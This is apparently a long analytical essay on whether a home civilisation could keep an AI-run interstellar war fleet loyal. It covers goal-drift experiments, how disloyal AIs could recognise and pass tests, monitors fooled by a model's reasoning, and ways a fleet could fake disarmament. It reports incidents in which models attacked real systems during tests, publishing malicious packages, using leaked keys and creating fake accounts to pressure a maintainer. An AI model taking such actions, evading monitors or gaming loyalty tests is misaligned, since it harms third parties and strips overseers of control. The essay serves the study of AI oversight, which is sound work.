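To win, the fleet may have to build factories, protect itself and gather power for decades. These are means to an end, but an AI that pursues them for long enough might come to treat them as goals in themselves, which AI researchers call intrinsification. Human organisations can also outlast their original goals. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio, helped to pay for a vaccine, and in 1958 turned to birth defects instead of closing. Its new purpose helped many babies, but a fleet that finds a new purpose after victory might choose a harmful one.

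Arike and colleagues tested for an early form of this. They told the models to cut emissions in the long run, but first to make money until the fund reached a certain size. When it did, the models had to notice, buy clean stocks and sell dirty ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the clean stocks after 64 quarters, when the record was more than 90,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write).

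Most of the failures were failures to act. The models went back to buying clean stocks more reliably than they sold the dirty ones they already owned, even though their instructions told them to sell. Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no mistakes in buying but kept more and more of its old holdings. The same failure in a fleet would be easy to miss, because the fleet would stop building factories when the war ended, as ordered, but never dismantle the ones it had.

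Distance from the original instructions was not the main cause of the drift, since filling the record with meaningless text of the same length caused little of it. The models seemed instead to copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, rereading the mandate won't be enough to prevent drift, because the fleet will also be reading 30 years of its own actions and may copy them.

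A fresh AI could take over when the war ends, but it would need to know what had happened. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters and drift, then handed its record to newer models for ten more. Several models that had not drifted on their own picked up the old model's drift, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. In a harder version, which included a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones.

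The effect was weaker in a second setting, a hospital emergency room where the models had orders to treat insured patients first. Some may not consider drift a serious failure in this case, since it meant treating the sickest patients first. Most models went back to following their orders after reading a record that showed drift. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue is easier than running a fund. Fighting a war is more like running a fund, so a fleet that resets its AI should give the new copy the facts about the war without the old copy's reasoning.

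### From simulated funds to decades of war

These experiments show that drift can happen without any fault in storage, that it often builds up gradually, and that a model which passes a simple test can fail after reading another model's record. They can't show how often a fleet would drift. The longest runs by Arike and colleagues covered a little over 100,000 tokens. An AI writing 50 tokens a second would produce that many in about half an hour, and roughly 470,000 times as many in 30 years.

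The goals were also much simpler than a fleet's. The models chose between two opposite aims, and the right choice was usually clear. They received their goals in written instructions, whereas home would probably train its goals into the fleet, which may make them harder to change. The newest of these models are already out of date, and drift in the basic test fell so much between 2025 and 2026 that a future fleet might drift far less than any of them. On the other hand, no investor in these simulations had a copy of the model to practise on.

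### The case for lasting stability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI systems could keep almost any goals for millions of years. People's goals change when they are hungry, when they age, when their friends change their minds and when they hear new arguments. An AI needn't have the first three problems, but it does have to learn, and the paper offers several ways to prevent learning from changing its goals.

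The institution that runs the AI systems can often reset them to a thoroughly tested version, and use majority votes to remove drift that is effectively random. When a task needs long experience, less experienced copies can supervise the system that does it. One copy might spend a month on a research problem while others, which spend much less time on it, approve or reject each idea. If an argument keeps causing trouble, the institution can train a simple AI to recognise it and keep it away from everyone else. None of these methods needs a link to home, so each distant colony could use them to keep the original goals.

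The paper calls the case for preserving information solid, but is "somewhat less certain" that AI systems would stay motivated to follow the stored goals. It reports finding neither a convincing objection to complete stability nor an argument that rules out every source of drift. It concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could remove almost all the internal drift it wanted to. Its confidence is highest for a civilisation that stays on Earth and is willing to give up technological progress and growth.

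A fleet at war can't stop learning, and it lacks another advantage that the paper relies on. The institution in the paper is already stronger than everyone else, so it can prevent rivals from building anything dangerous. The paper makes an exception for alien civilisations, which might be just as strong as the institution when the two meet. A rogue colony is much more like an alien civilisation than like one of those rivals.

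Error-correcting codes would remain the most effective safeguard in such a war, because the colony can't corrupt data on ships it hasn't reached. Resets and majority votes would still remove gradual or random drift, but neither would help against an argument that persuades a fresh copy of the fleet's AI. Blocking dangerous arguments would work only until the colony wrote a new one.

Supervision by less exposed copies is harder to defeat, because the colony would have to corrupt the AI that studies it and also get the result past supervisors who see only a short report. Their review takes too long for combat, where a ship may have seconds to react. But a fleet usually has days or months to decide whether to accept a truce, change its aims or build more factories, and drift in those decisions would do the most damage. Home could let each ship fight as it has learned to and require fresh supervisors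 to approve larger decisions. The supervisors would sometimes reject good ideas because they lacked the experience to understand them, so this arrangement would keep the fleet's goals more stable but make it fight less well.

### Independent and shared failures

A large fleet may split into many forces, each fighting in a different part of the system. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of drifting during the war. If 1,000 forces fail independently, the chance that at least one drifts is

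1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each force independently has a one in 1,000 chance of drifting, the chance that at least one drifts is about 10% with 100 forces and a near certainty with 10,000. To keep that risk below 1% with 1,000 forces, each force's chance of drifting would have to be about one in 100,000.

Nobody has measured a failure rate anywhere near that low. In the tests by Arike and colleagues that included a change of goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.2% per run. Home would need about 3,000 flawless runs to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%, and each run would have to simulate a whole war.

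Home could instead use one AI design throughout the fleet. If every force carried an exact copy and all the copies reacted alike, either all of them would fail or none would. The table compares these options with a compromise, using an assumed 0.1% chance that each design drifts.

| Arrangement of 1,000 forces | Chance that any drift | Number that drift if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| All fail independently | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
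| Ten designs, 100 copies of each | 1% | Usually 100 |
| One design | 0.1% | 1,000 |

An average of one force drifts per war in every row, but the rows differ in whether any loyal forces are left to deal with the rogue ones. If 998 loyal forces can quickly destroy two rogue ones, independent failures are safer. But if a single rogue force could escape and found its own colony, home would do better with identical copies, because independent failures carry a 63% chance of producing at least one rogue force.

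Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because forces with the same AI would have different experiences. The 0.1% in the table covers only accidents. If the colony captured a copy, it could search for a flaw that every copy shares, and the chance that all of them fail could then be far higher. With ten designs, the colony would have to capture ten kinds of ship and find ten flaws. Against an enemy this capable, a few well-tested designs look better than either extreme.

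### When home changes instead

Values at home are at least as likely to change during the mission as the fleet's. Suppose Britain had sent a fleet in 1750 to a star 100 light-years away at half the speed of light. If every safeguard had worked, the fleet would have arrived in 1950 still carrying out the wishes of a government that regarded the slave trade as ordinary business.

Methods that prevent drift can't easily distinguish corruption from moral progress. Forethought suggests a test in which a less informed copy of an AI hears a fair summary of what a more informed copy now wants. If the first copy is confident that the second has broken a rule the first never wanted broken, the second has probably drifted. But a member of Parliament from 1750 would have said the same about the Parliament of 1950. Forethought acknowledges that its methods can also block changes that come from reflection,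 which many people would want to keep.

Home could broadcast its new values for the fleet to adopt. But Menon and colleagues warn that an AI that resists pressure to change its goals may also resist legitimate changes. In one of their tests, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models, so the problem is not inevitable. But a fleet that changes its values this readily would also serve any faction that captured the keys used to authenticate home's broadcasts.

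An update to the fleet's values would also take a century to reach a fleet 100 light-years away. By the time it arrives, people at home may have given AI systems full legal rights and come to regard the fleet's campaign as a massacre. If the fleet's makers reject its goals and cannot change them, the fleet is a rogue AI in the same sense as the colony's AI, even if it still has exactly the goals it was built with.

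## Checking whether the fleet is loyal

The best time to catch a disloyal fleet is before launch, while engineers can still switch it off. Once the fleet has left, only other AI systems are close enough to supervise it. After the battle, people at home will depend mostly on delayed observations and the fleet's own reports. Loyalty here means trying to carry out the mandate as the people at home intended it. A loyal fleet can still make terrible mistakes, and most of the evidence from present AI concerns such mistakes rather than disloyalty.

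### Rehearsing the war

Testers can put the fleet's AI through simulated campaigns. They might offer it a false surrender, hide captives in a factory on its target list, or let it win and see whether it disarms as ordered. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes a much smaller test of this kind, which Souly, Kirk and colleagues ran for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. They had four AI models work as coding assistants in an AI lab to see whether any would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case.

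Home could not rehearse the whole war often enough to show a failure rate below 0.1%, which would take 3,000 flawless runs. If 1,000 forces fight for 30 years, each run takes 30,000 years of AI work, so 3,000 runs would take 90 million. Home would also have to run the AI that plays the colony. Finishing sooner would require more computers at once, without reducing the total work. Home may not have time for long tests, because the colony keeps growing.

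Testers would have to simulate only excerpts of the mission, such as a week of battle that begins with an invented record of the previous 20 years. An excerpt can't show a change that takes the full 20 years to develop. The simulated colony also can't be cleverer than the AI that plays it, while the real colony may have spent decades improving itself.

A capable AI may also realise that it is in a test. If it is disloyal, it can behave well until launch day. Even a loyal AI may behave differently than it would in war, because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

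### When the targets were real

Something close to this happened in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

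In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to get into that company's database. Throughout, the model kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

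Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. So it could recognise real evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged it.

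The other models went wrong in different ways. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the quit command didn't work, so it carried on and broke into somebody else's machine.

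Anthropic calls the two recurring problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, so these models were not disloyal in the way that matters most to home. The incidents also seem rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, because it had never tried an exercise that had conflicting signs about whether it was real and no solution within the rules.

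Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Home would also be tempted to draw strong conclusions about a fleet's beliefs from its explanation of why it destroyed a habitat.

### Replaying the decision to attack

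UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an AI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 attempts. This time the testers had left the internet on deliberately, as was their normal practice. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that nobody was harmed.

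Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run from just before the model submitted the code, with simulated responses and no internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

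Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models.

Interviews are therefore a poor test of a fleet. It could answer every question about captives correctly, without lying, and still fire on them. Its answers may also depend on who it thinks is listening. In Anthropic's study, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

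Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all of them concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that an AI must be running the project, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

Newer models do better. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

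### Which war is the real one

A fleet that has fought thousands of simulated wars might mistake the real one for another exercise. It could then destroy the factories that power two million captives, believing the captives were simulated too. Loyalty tests might not reveal this mistake, because the fleet would still be trying to do what home wanted.

The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they were cut off from the internet, whereas home would be telling the truth when it told the fleet that the war was real. But home would probably have said the same in rehearsals, because a rehearsal is a poor test if the fleet knows it is one. After being told that 10,000 simulated wars were real, the fleet would have little reason to believe home about the actual war.

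Home could promise never to call a simulated war real. The fleet could then trust an announcement that a war was real, but it would also know that every war without one was a test. Home therefore can't both run tests that the fleet is unable to recognise and have a fleet that reliably knows when a war is real.

A fleet that behaves the same way in either case would avoid the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it knows it is in a simulation. Under that rule, an AI that killed captives because they were only simulated would fail home's test.

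Telling the fleet the truth more forcefully may also help, but only to a limited extent. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it stated this in its reasoning rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. A single flat statement that the site was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

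A fleet could make Opus 4.7's mistake even if it knew the war was real. Suppose some people have escaped from the colony and built a habitat around a nearby moon. The fleet might attack it just because it is in the target system. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, the model touched the real company's site in about 69% of runs. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A fleet has no operator within reach, so its mandate would have to specify in advance who is not a target. Notices would be less reliable, because the colony could post them too.

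These percentages are less useful than the finding that good evidence may do little to stop an AI that has already committed to a plan. They are poor estimates of how often a fleet would go wrong, because the models were doing exercises that lasted about a day and required them to attack something, and home would train its fleet for the situations where these models failed.

### Tests that a disloyal AI can recognise

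A test can mislead home more seriously if the AI is hiding its goals. Suppose home thinks there is a 5% chance that the fleet's AI is disloyal, and its test catches 80% of disloyal AIs but wrongly fails 5% of loyal ones. Of 10,000 such AIs, 500 are disloyal, and 100 of these pass. Another 9,500 are loyal, and 9,025 of these pass. After a pass, the chance of disloyalty is therefore

100 / (100 + 9,025) ≈ 1.1%.

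That is a large improvement for one test. But if a disloyal AI has a chance r of recognising the test, and behaves perfectly whenever it does, the test catches only 80% × (1 − r) of disloyal AIs.

| Chance of recognising the test | Disloyal AIs caught | Chance of disloyalty after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 8% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 5.2% |

In the last row, a pass slightly raises the chance of disloyalty, because loyal AIs sometimes fail and disloyal ones never do.

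More tests of the same kind may not help. If the errors in each test were independent and disloyal AIs recognised none of the tests, two passes would reduce the risk to about 0.2%. If half of disloyal AIs recognise every test and the rest recognise none, two passes leave a risk of 2.9%, and more passes don't reduce it further.

Home also has to decide what to do with an AI that fails. In the original example, 475 loyal AIs and 400 disloyal ones fail, so a failed AI is still slightly more likely to be loyal. Retraining it until it passes could simply teach it to pass the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the same worry about the alignment benchmarks that AI companies publish, since it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game them. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, and a fleet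 would have to stay loyal for decades.

Current models already recognise tests often enough to make the results harder to trust. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, out of their replay results because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust its behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test.

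An AI that recognises a test may behave worse or better than it otherwise would. If it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, it may attack more freely because it believes the victims are fake. Whenever Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, it treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in its reasoning. An AI that suspects its alignment is being tested tends to hold back. The first effect could lead home to reject a decent fleet, which would be expensive, and the second could lead it to launch a disloyal one.

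### Inspecting the AI's internal workings

A disloyal AI can control what it says and does during a test, so engineers would also want to examine the computation behind its behaviour. Anthropic tried this with two tools on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. A natural language autoencoder writes a paragraph describing what the model's internal activity represents at a given moment. The template lens measures how closely that activity resembles the pattern that usually comes before a particular word.

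The autoencoder and the template lens both found hints of doubt that the model had not expressed. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, versus 8.2% in comparable text.

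These differences are small, and the autoencoder can produce false information. Anthropic calls the results weakly suggestive and has more confidence in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, which researchers have more experience interpreting. But a disloyal AI would find that reasoning and those answers the easiest evidence to control.

Even a mediocre inspection tool would be useful if recognising a test didn't help an AI to pass it. In the worst row of the table, an AI that passes still has a 5.2% chance of being disloyal. If an inspection catches half of all disloyal AIs and wrongly fails 5% of loyal ones, an AI that also passes the inspection has a 2.8% chance of being disloyal.

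It is hard to know what the tool catches, because engineers need examples of disloyal AI to calibrate it. If the AI that founded the colony was built at home and a copy remains there, engineers should test the tool on that copy first. If the tool finds nothing wrong with the copy, its results should not reassure anyone about the fleet, although the colony's AI may have been harmless at launch and changed later.

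### An outside review of one company's evidence

A fleet's makers would presumably combine all these checks into a single argument, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does for misalignment in the company's own models. The report argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting everything they do is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and acknowledges that some forms may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects. For a fleet, the most important context is a war at the colony, which testers can't reproduce.

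*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

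This was a fairly quick review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although METR says that nothing was removed and no conclusions were changed. Even so, the reasoning is a problem for home, because a fleet able to defeat a star system run by an AI can't also be too limited to cause a catastrophe. Home would therefore have to rely on the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

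### Supervisors on board

People can supervise an AI on Earth fairly closely. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Somebody stopped the run after another two and a half hours. With an agent ten light-years away, the same response would take more than 20 years.

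In the fleet, the AI supervisors that approve the commander's larger decisions would do this work. But a supervisor that reads the commander's reasoning can be persuaded by it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI that reviews records after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it believed the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

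Hiding the reasoning from a monitor can also make it miss harm. In the incident with the unreleased research model, the monitor probably noticed the harm only because the model wrote about it. A fleet would benefit from having some supervisors that see the commander's reasoning and others that see only its actions and their results.

The timing of a reminder also matters. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work came in between. A supervisor should therefore repeat the relevant part of the mandate just before each irreversible attack, instead of relying on a briefing at the start of the campaign.

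Supervisors copied from the commander would probably share its flaws, as copied judges would. Supervisors from different makers could still drift in the same way as the commander, because they would live through the same war. If the colony has broken 20 truces, for example, both the commander and a supervisor that watched may have learned to ignore the next offer. Supervisors would be less affected if the fleet regularly reset them, and the results from the copies of Mythos 5 that judged the evidence piece by piece suggest that a fresh look can help a great deal.

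A much simpler supervisor might only count ships and factories and cut off their supplies when the total passed a fixed limit. It would understand too little for the colony to persuade it of anything. It also couldn't judge whether a surrender was sincere, so it would have to work alongside the cleverer supervisors.

### Evidence from ten light-years away

Eventually the fleet reports that it has won and disarmed. Rein advises treating an AI's reports, reasoning and logs as untrusted input if the AI might be an adversary. People at home therefore need evidence from a source other than the fleet.

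Telescopes are the most independent source of evidence. An array 1,000 km wide could distinguish objects about 60 km apart at ten light-years in visible light, so observers at home could watch large structures disappear but couldn't count ships. Seeing details 100 metres across would require an array about 580,000 km wide, or one and a half times the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

Heat is more revealing, because every working factory has to get rid of it. But a mirror 1 km across would collect only about one infrared photon every three seconds from a factory that gives off one gigawatt, and it would have to detect these photons beside a star that, if it resembles the Sun, gives off 4 × 10¹⁷ times as much power. Home could probably detect a large industry that was still running, but it could not tell whether the fleet had scrapped a factory or only switched it off. A disloyal fleet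 could therefore fake disarmament for years by leaving the factories switched off, and it could stage a victory by blowing up empty ones.

Home could send separate observer probes to look more closely. They should have no weapons or factories, run simple software written by different makers, and ignore all messages from the fleet. A probe flying through at half the speed of light would cross a region 100 AU wide in about 28 hours. With a one-metre mirror, it could make out details about 90 km across from a distance of one AU, or about 90 metres across from 150,000 km. Home would need many probes on different paths, and each could choose its path at random late in the voyage to give the fleet little time to hide evidence.

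A disloyal fleet could shoot down the observer probes, but home could learn something from their silence. Suppose dust destroys one probe in ten. Losing a single probe would be weak evidence of an attack, but the chance of losing all five of five probes to dust would be one in 100,000. Home would then have good reason to suspect an attack, though it might not know whether the fleet or a surviving part of the colony was responsible.

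Signed records have a narrower use, because a signature proves which ship sent a report but not whether the report is true. The fleet's computers could also add a digital fingerprint of each log entry to the next one, so that if an old entry were changed, the fingerprints would no longer match. If the fleet sent the latest fingerprint home every day, it couldn't rewrite its records after seeing how the war turned out without being detected, so any lies would have to be consistent from the beginning.

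Observers at home can catch some of those lies as they arrive. Radio and light travel at the same speed, so a report that the fleet has just destroyed a 200 km shipyard should reach home together with the light of the explosion. If they see no explosion, or see it three days before the report arrives, the discrepancy needs an explanation. This works only for events visible from home, so it can't test a claim that a dark asteroid contains nothing.

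All of this evidence is ten years old when it reaches home. Suppose an observer passes through in year 25 and correctly reports that the fleet has scrapped everything except one small factory. The report arrives in year 35. If the number of factories has doubled every year since the observation, there are now about 1,000.

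## Deciding whether to send a fleet at all

A fleet is worth sending only if it is likely to prevent more harm than it does. Home can put this as a rule and launch only if

B > C + qR.

B is the harm home expects the fleet to prevent, and C is the expense and harm of the campaign itself, including the people it would kill. The last term is the chance the fleet turns rogue (q) multiplied by the harm it would then do (R). The rule is ordinary expected-value reasoning. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so the numbers below only illustrate how they trade off.

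Suppose the colony would do 100 units of harm if home left it alone. A campaign has a 60% chance of ending cleanly, a 30% chance of failing, and a 10% chance of destroying the colony but leaving a rogue fleet. The fleet therefore has a 70% chance of destroying the colony, which prevents 70 units of harm on average. But a failed attack might make the colony 50% more harmful, because it would treat home as an enemy. That would add 15 units of harm on average, so B is 55. If C is 5, home should launch only if qR is below 50. With q at 10%, this means launching only if a rogue fleet would do less than 500 units of harm, five times what the colony would do if left alone.

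That margin is smaller than it looks, because a fleet able to beat the colony may be more dangerous than the colony if it too goes rogue. It would be the strongest force in the system and would hold whatever industry survived the war. It would also have far more information than the colony about home's codes and defences. But not every rogue fleet would use these advantages. One that refused to scrap its factories but never left the system might do less harm than the colony had.

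A stronger fleet raises both sides of the inequality. Suppose doubling the fleet's size raises the chance of destroying the colony from 70% to 80%. That prevents another 15 units of expected harm, including the harm that failed attacks would have caused. But if doubling the size also doubles the harm a rogue fleet could do, from 300 units to 600, the expected harm from a rogue fleet rises by 30. Home would do better with the smaller fleet, even though that fleet is more likely to lose.

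The colony may also have launched probes before the fleet arrives. If there is an even chance of this, and destroying the colony prevents no harm once probes have left, B falls from 55 to 20. The war is now worth fighting only if a rogue fleet would do less than 150 units of harm.

Under this rule, Home only needs to show that q is below (B − C)/R, which is easier than proving that its fleet is almost perfectly safe. In the original example, q only has to be below 5%, even if a rogue fleet would do ten times as much harm as the colony. About 60 flawless rehearsals would support that figure, compared with 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%, although rehearsals provide little evidence if the AI can recognise them.

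### When one campaign leads to another

A failed campaign may call for another. To see how this could escalate, suppose every campaign has the same three outcomes. It ends cleanly (60%), leaves the colony alive and spread to k sites (30%), or leaves a rogue fleet at one site (10%). Home then sends a new fleet to every rogue site. On average, each campaign leaves

0.3k + 0.1

rogue sites. If k is 2, the average is 0.7, so the first campaign leads to 0.7 more, those lead to 0.49 more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 campaigns. If the average is above 1, the wars can multiply faster than home ends them.

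| Sites after a failure (k) | Rogue sites left per campaign | Average number of campaigns | Chance that the wars never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.0 | No finite average | 0% |
| 4 | 1.3 | No finite average | 19% |
| 10 | 3.1 | No finite average | 33% |

At k = 4, the wars still end in 81% of cases, usually because an early campaign succeeds. (This figure solves s = 0.6 + 0.1s + 0.3s⁴, where s is the chance that the wars following from one site all end.) In the other 19%, the number of rogue sites grows without limit.

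These results depend much more on the colony's chance to spread than on the fleet's loyalty. With k at 4, a perfectly loyal fleet would lower the average only from 1.3 to 1.2. Halving the chance of failure, from 30% to 15%, would lower it to 0.7. This is partly because the model counts a rogue fleet as a single site. If a rogue fleet also spread to k sites, the average would be 0.4k, and the wars could go on forever at k = 3.

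The model also assumes that the odds never change. Home would learn from its failures, but so would the surviving colonies, each of which would already have beaten a fleet. The campaigns also wouldn't be independent if home used the same AI in all of them, because a single flaw could ruin every one.

Sending a fleet could still be right if the average is above 1, because the colony might have spread to a hundred systems without any war. In that case, though, home should decide before the first launch whether it would send a second fleet, and even a fifth, because a government that fights one campaign, fails and then loses interest has probably made its position worse. At ten light-years and half the speed of light, each round takes at least 30 years from launch to news of the result.

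### Leaving the colony alone, or containing it

Home has at least six alternatives to sending a fleet.

| Option | What it could achieve | What home must delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the colony alone | Avoids a war, but doesn't limit the colony | Nothing |
| Defend near home | Protects home, but not other stars or captives | Fast firing decisions, which people can supervise |
| Strike without general AI | Might destroy a young colony | The final choice among listed targets |
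| Deter | Might prevent an attack on home | Retaliation after home is gone |
| Bargain | Might limit the colony's spread | Little, unless home sends inspectors |
| Wait | Might produce a safer fleet, but the colony grows | Nothing yet |

Leaving the colony alone is less reckless than it sounds. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that Hobbes's cycle of violence depends on scarce resources and a rival who might take them. Colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have less to fight over. Milan Cirkovic argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that plundering another star system makes little sense when billions of stars are undefended. The inhabitants could also destroy whatever the raiders came for.

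Both arguments suggest that the colony has little reason to steal from home. They are little comfort to people worried about its spread, since it would go to the undefended stars instead, and any captives would be no better off.

Forethought describes a more extreme danger, in which a reckless civilisation triggers vacuum decay. This hypothetical change in the laws of physics would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger it deliberately. If so, no defence near home would help. But attacking the colony might make vacuum decay more likely, because an AI about to lose has less reason to hold back. And if home counts this danger on the colony's side of the rule, it must also count the danger on the fleet's side.

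Defending home is easier to justify than sending a fleet, because people can supervise weapons a few light-minutes away, replace their software and switch them off. Home also benefits from the defender's advantage in space. Since the colony's direction is known, defenders could place telescopes towards it for early warning. If a telescope one light-month out spotted a passing projectile flying at 0.9c, its signal would reach home about 3.3 days before the projectile. Home would have 18 minutes of warning if it first saw the projectile 20 astronomical units away.

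Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, makes a similar point about asteroid defence. A country spreads its defences out instead of packing them around its border, and stations across the solar system could reach more asteroids sooner. He also discusses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's worry that whoever can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it. Defensive stations run by AI would have the same drawback. If one went wrong, people could respond in hours instead of decades, but it would already be within range of their cities.

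Home could also try to contain the colony by posting guards at nearby stars to destroy its probes. Each guard would need an AI that people at home couldn't supervise, so containment would gradually bring back the problem it was meant to avoid. If each guard had a 1% chance of going rogue, the chance that at least one of 50 would do so is about 40%. Doubling the radius of the guarded region would multiply the number of stars to guard by about eight.

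The colony might also mistake the guards for an invasion force. In his Nautilus essay, Phil Torres describes the security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection and the other sees this as preparation for an attack. Light-lag makes the dilemma harder to resolve, because by the time either side gets an explanation it asked for, the forces will be 20 years older.

### Striking without general AI

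A kill vehicle with a short target list can't found a colony, so qR nearly drops out of the rule. Suppose such a strike uses resources worth 1 unit and has only a 40% chance of destroying the colony. On average, it prevents 40 units of harm but causes 30 by provoking the colony when it fails. After subtracting the resources used, the net gain is 9. The fleet's net gain in the original example is 50 − 0.1R, so the strike is the better choice if a rogue fleet would do more than about 410 units of harm, even though the fleet is much more likely to win.

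The comparison changes if the colony holds captives, since the strike would probably kill them and their deaths would count towards C. A strike is also possible only while the colony is young enough to hit, and home may not learn of it in time.

### Threats and bargains

Home could threaten to retaliate if the colony attacks. Torres doubts that deterrence would work in a crowded galaxy, where a victim might not know whom to blame. Home would know that the colony was responsible, at least until the colony spreads. Torres also warns that a civilisation might strike first merely because it fears being attacked someday. A strong enough retaliatory force reduces the temptation to strike first only if the other side believes that some of the force would survive.

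Deterring the colony from launching probes is much harder. Home would see a launch ten years late, and a beam fired immediately would take another ten years to reach the colony, so the probes would have a 20-year start. An AI that cared more about its goals than about any particular copy of itself might accept the loss of its first star in exchange for several others.

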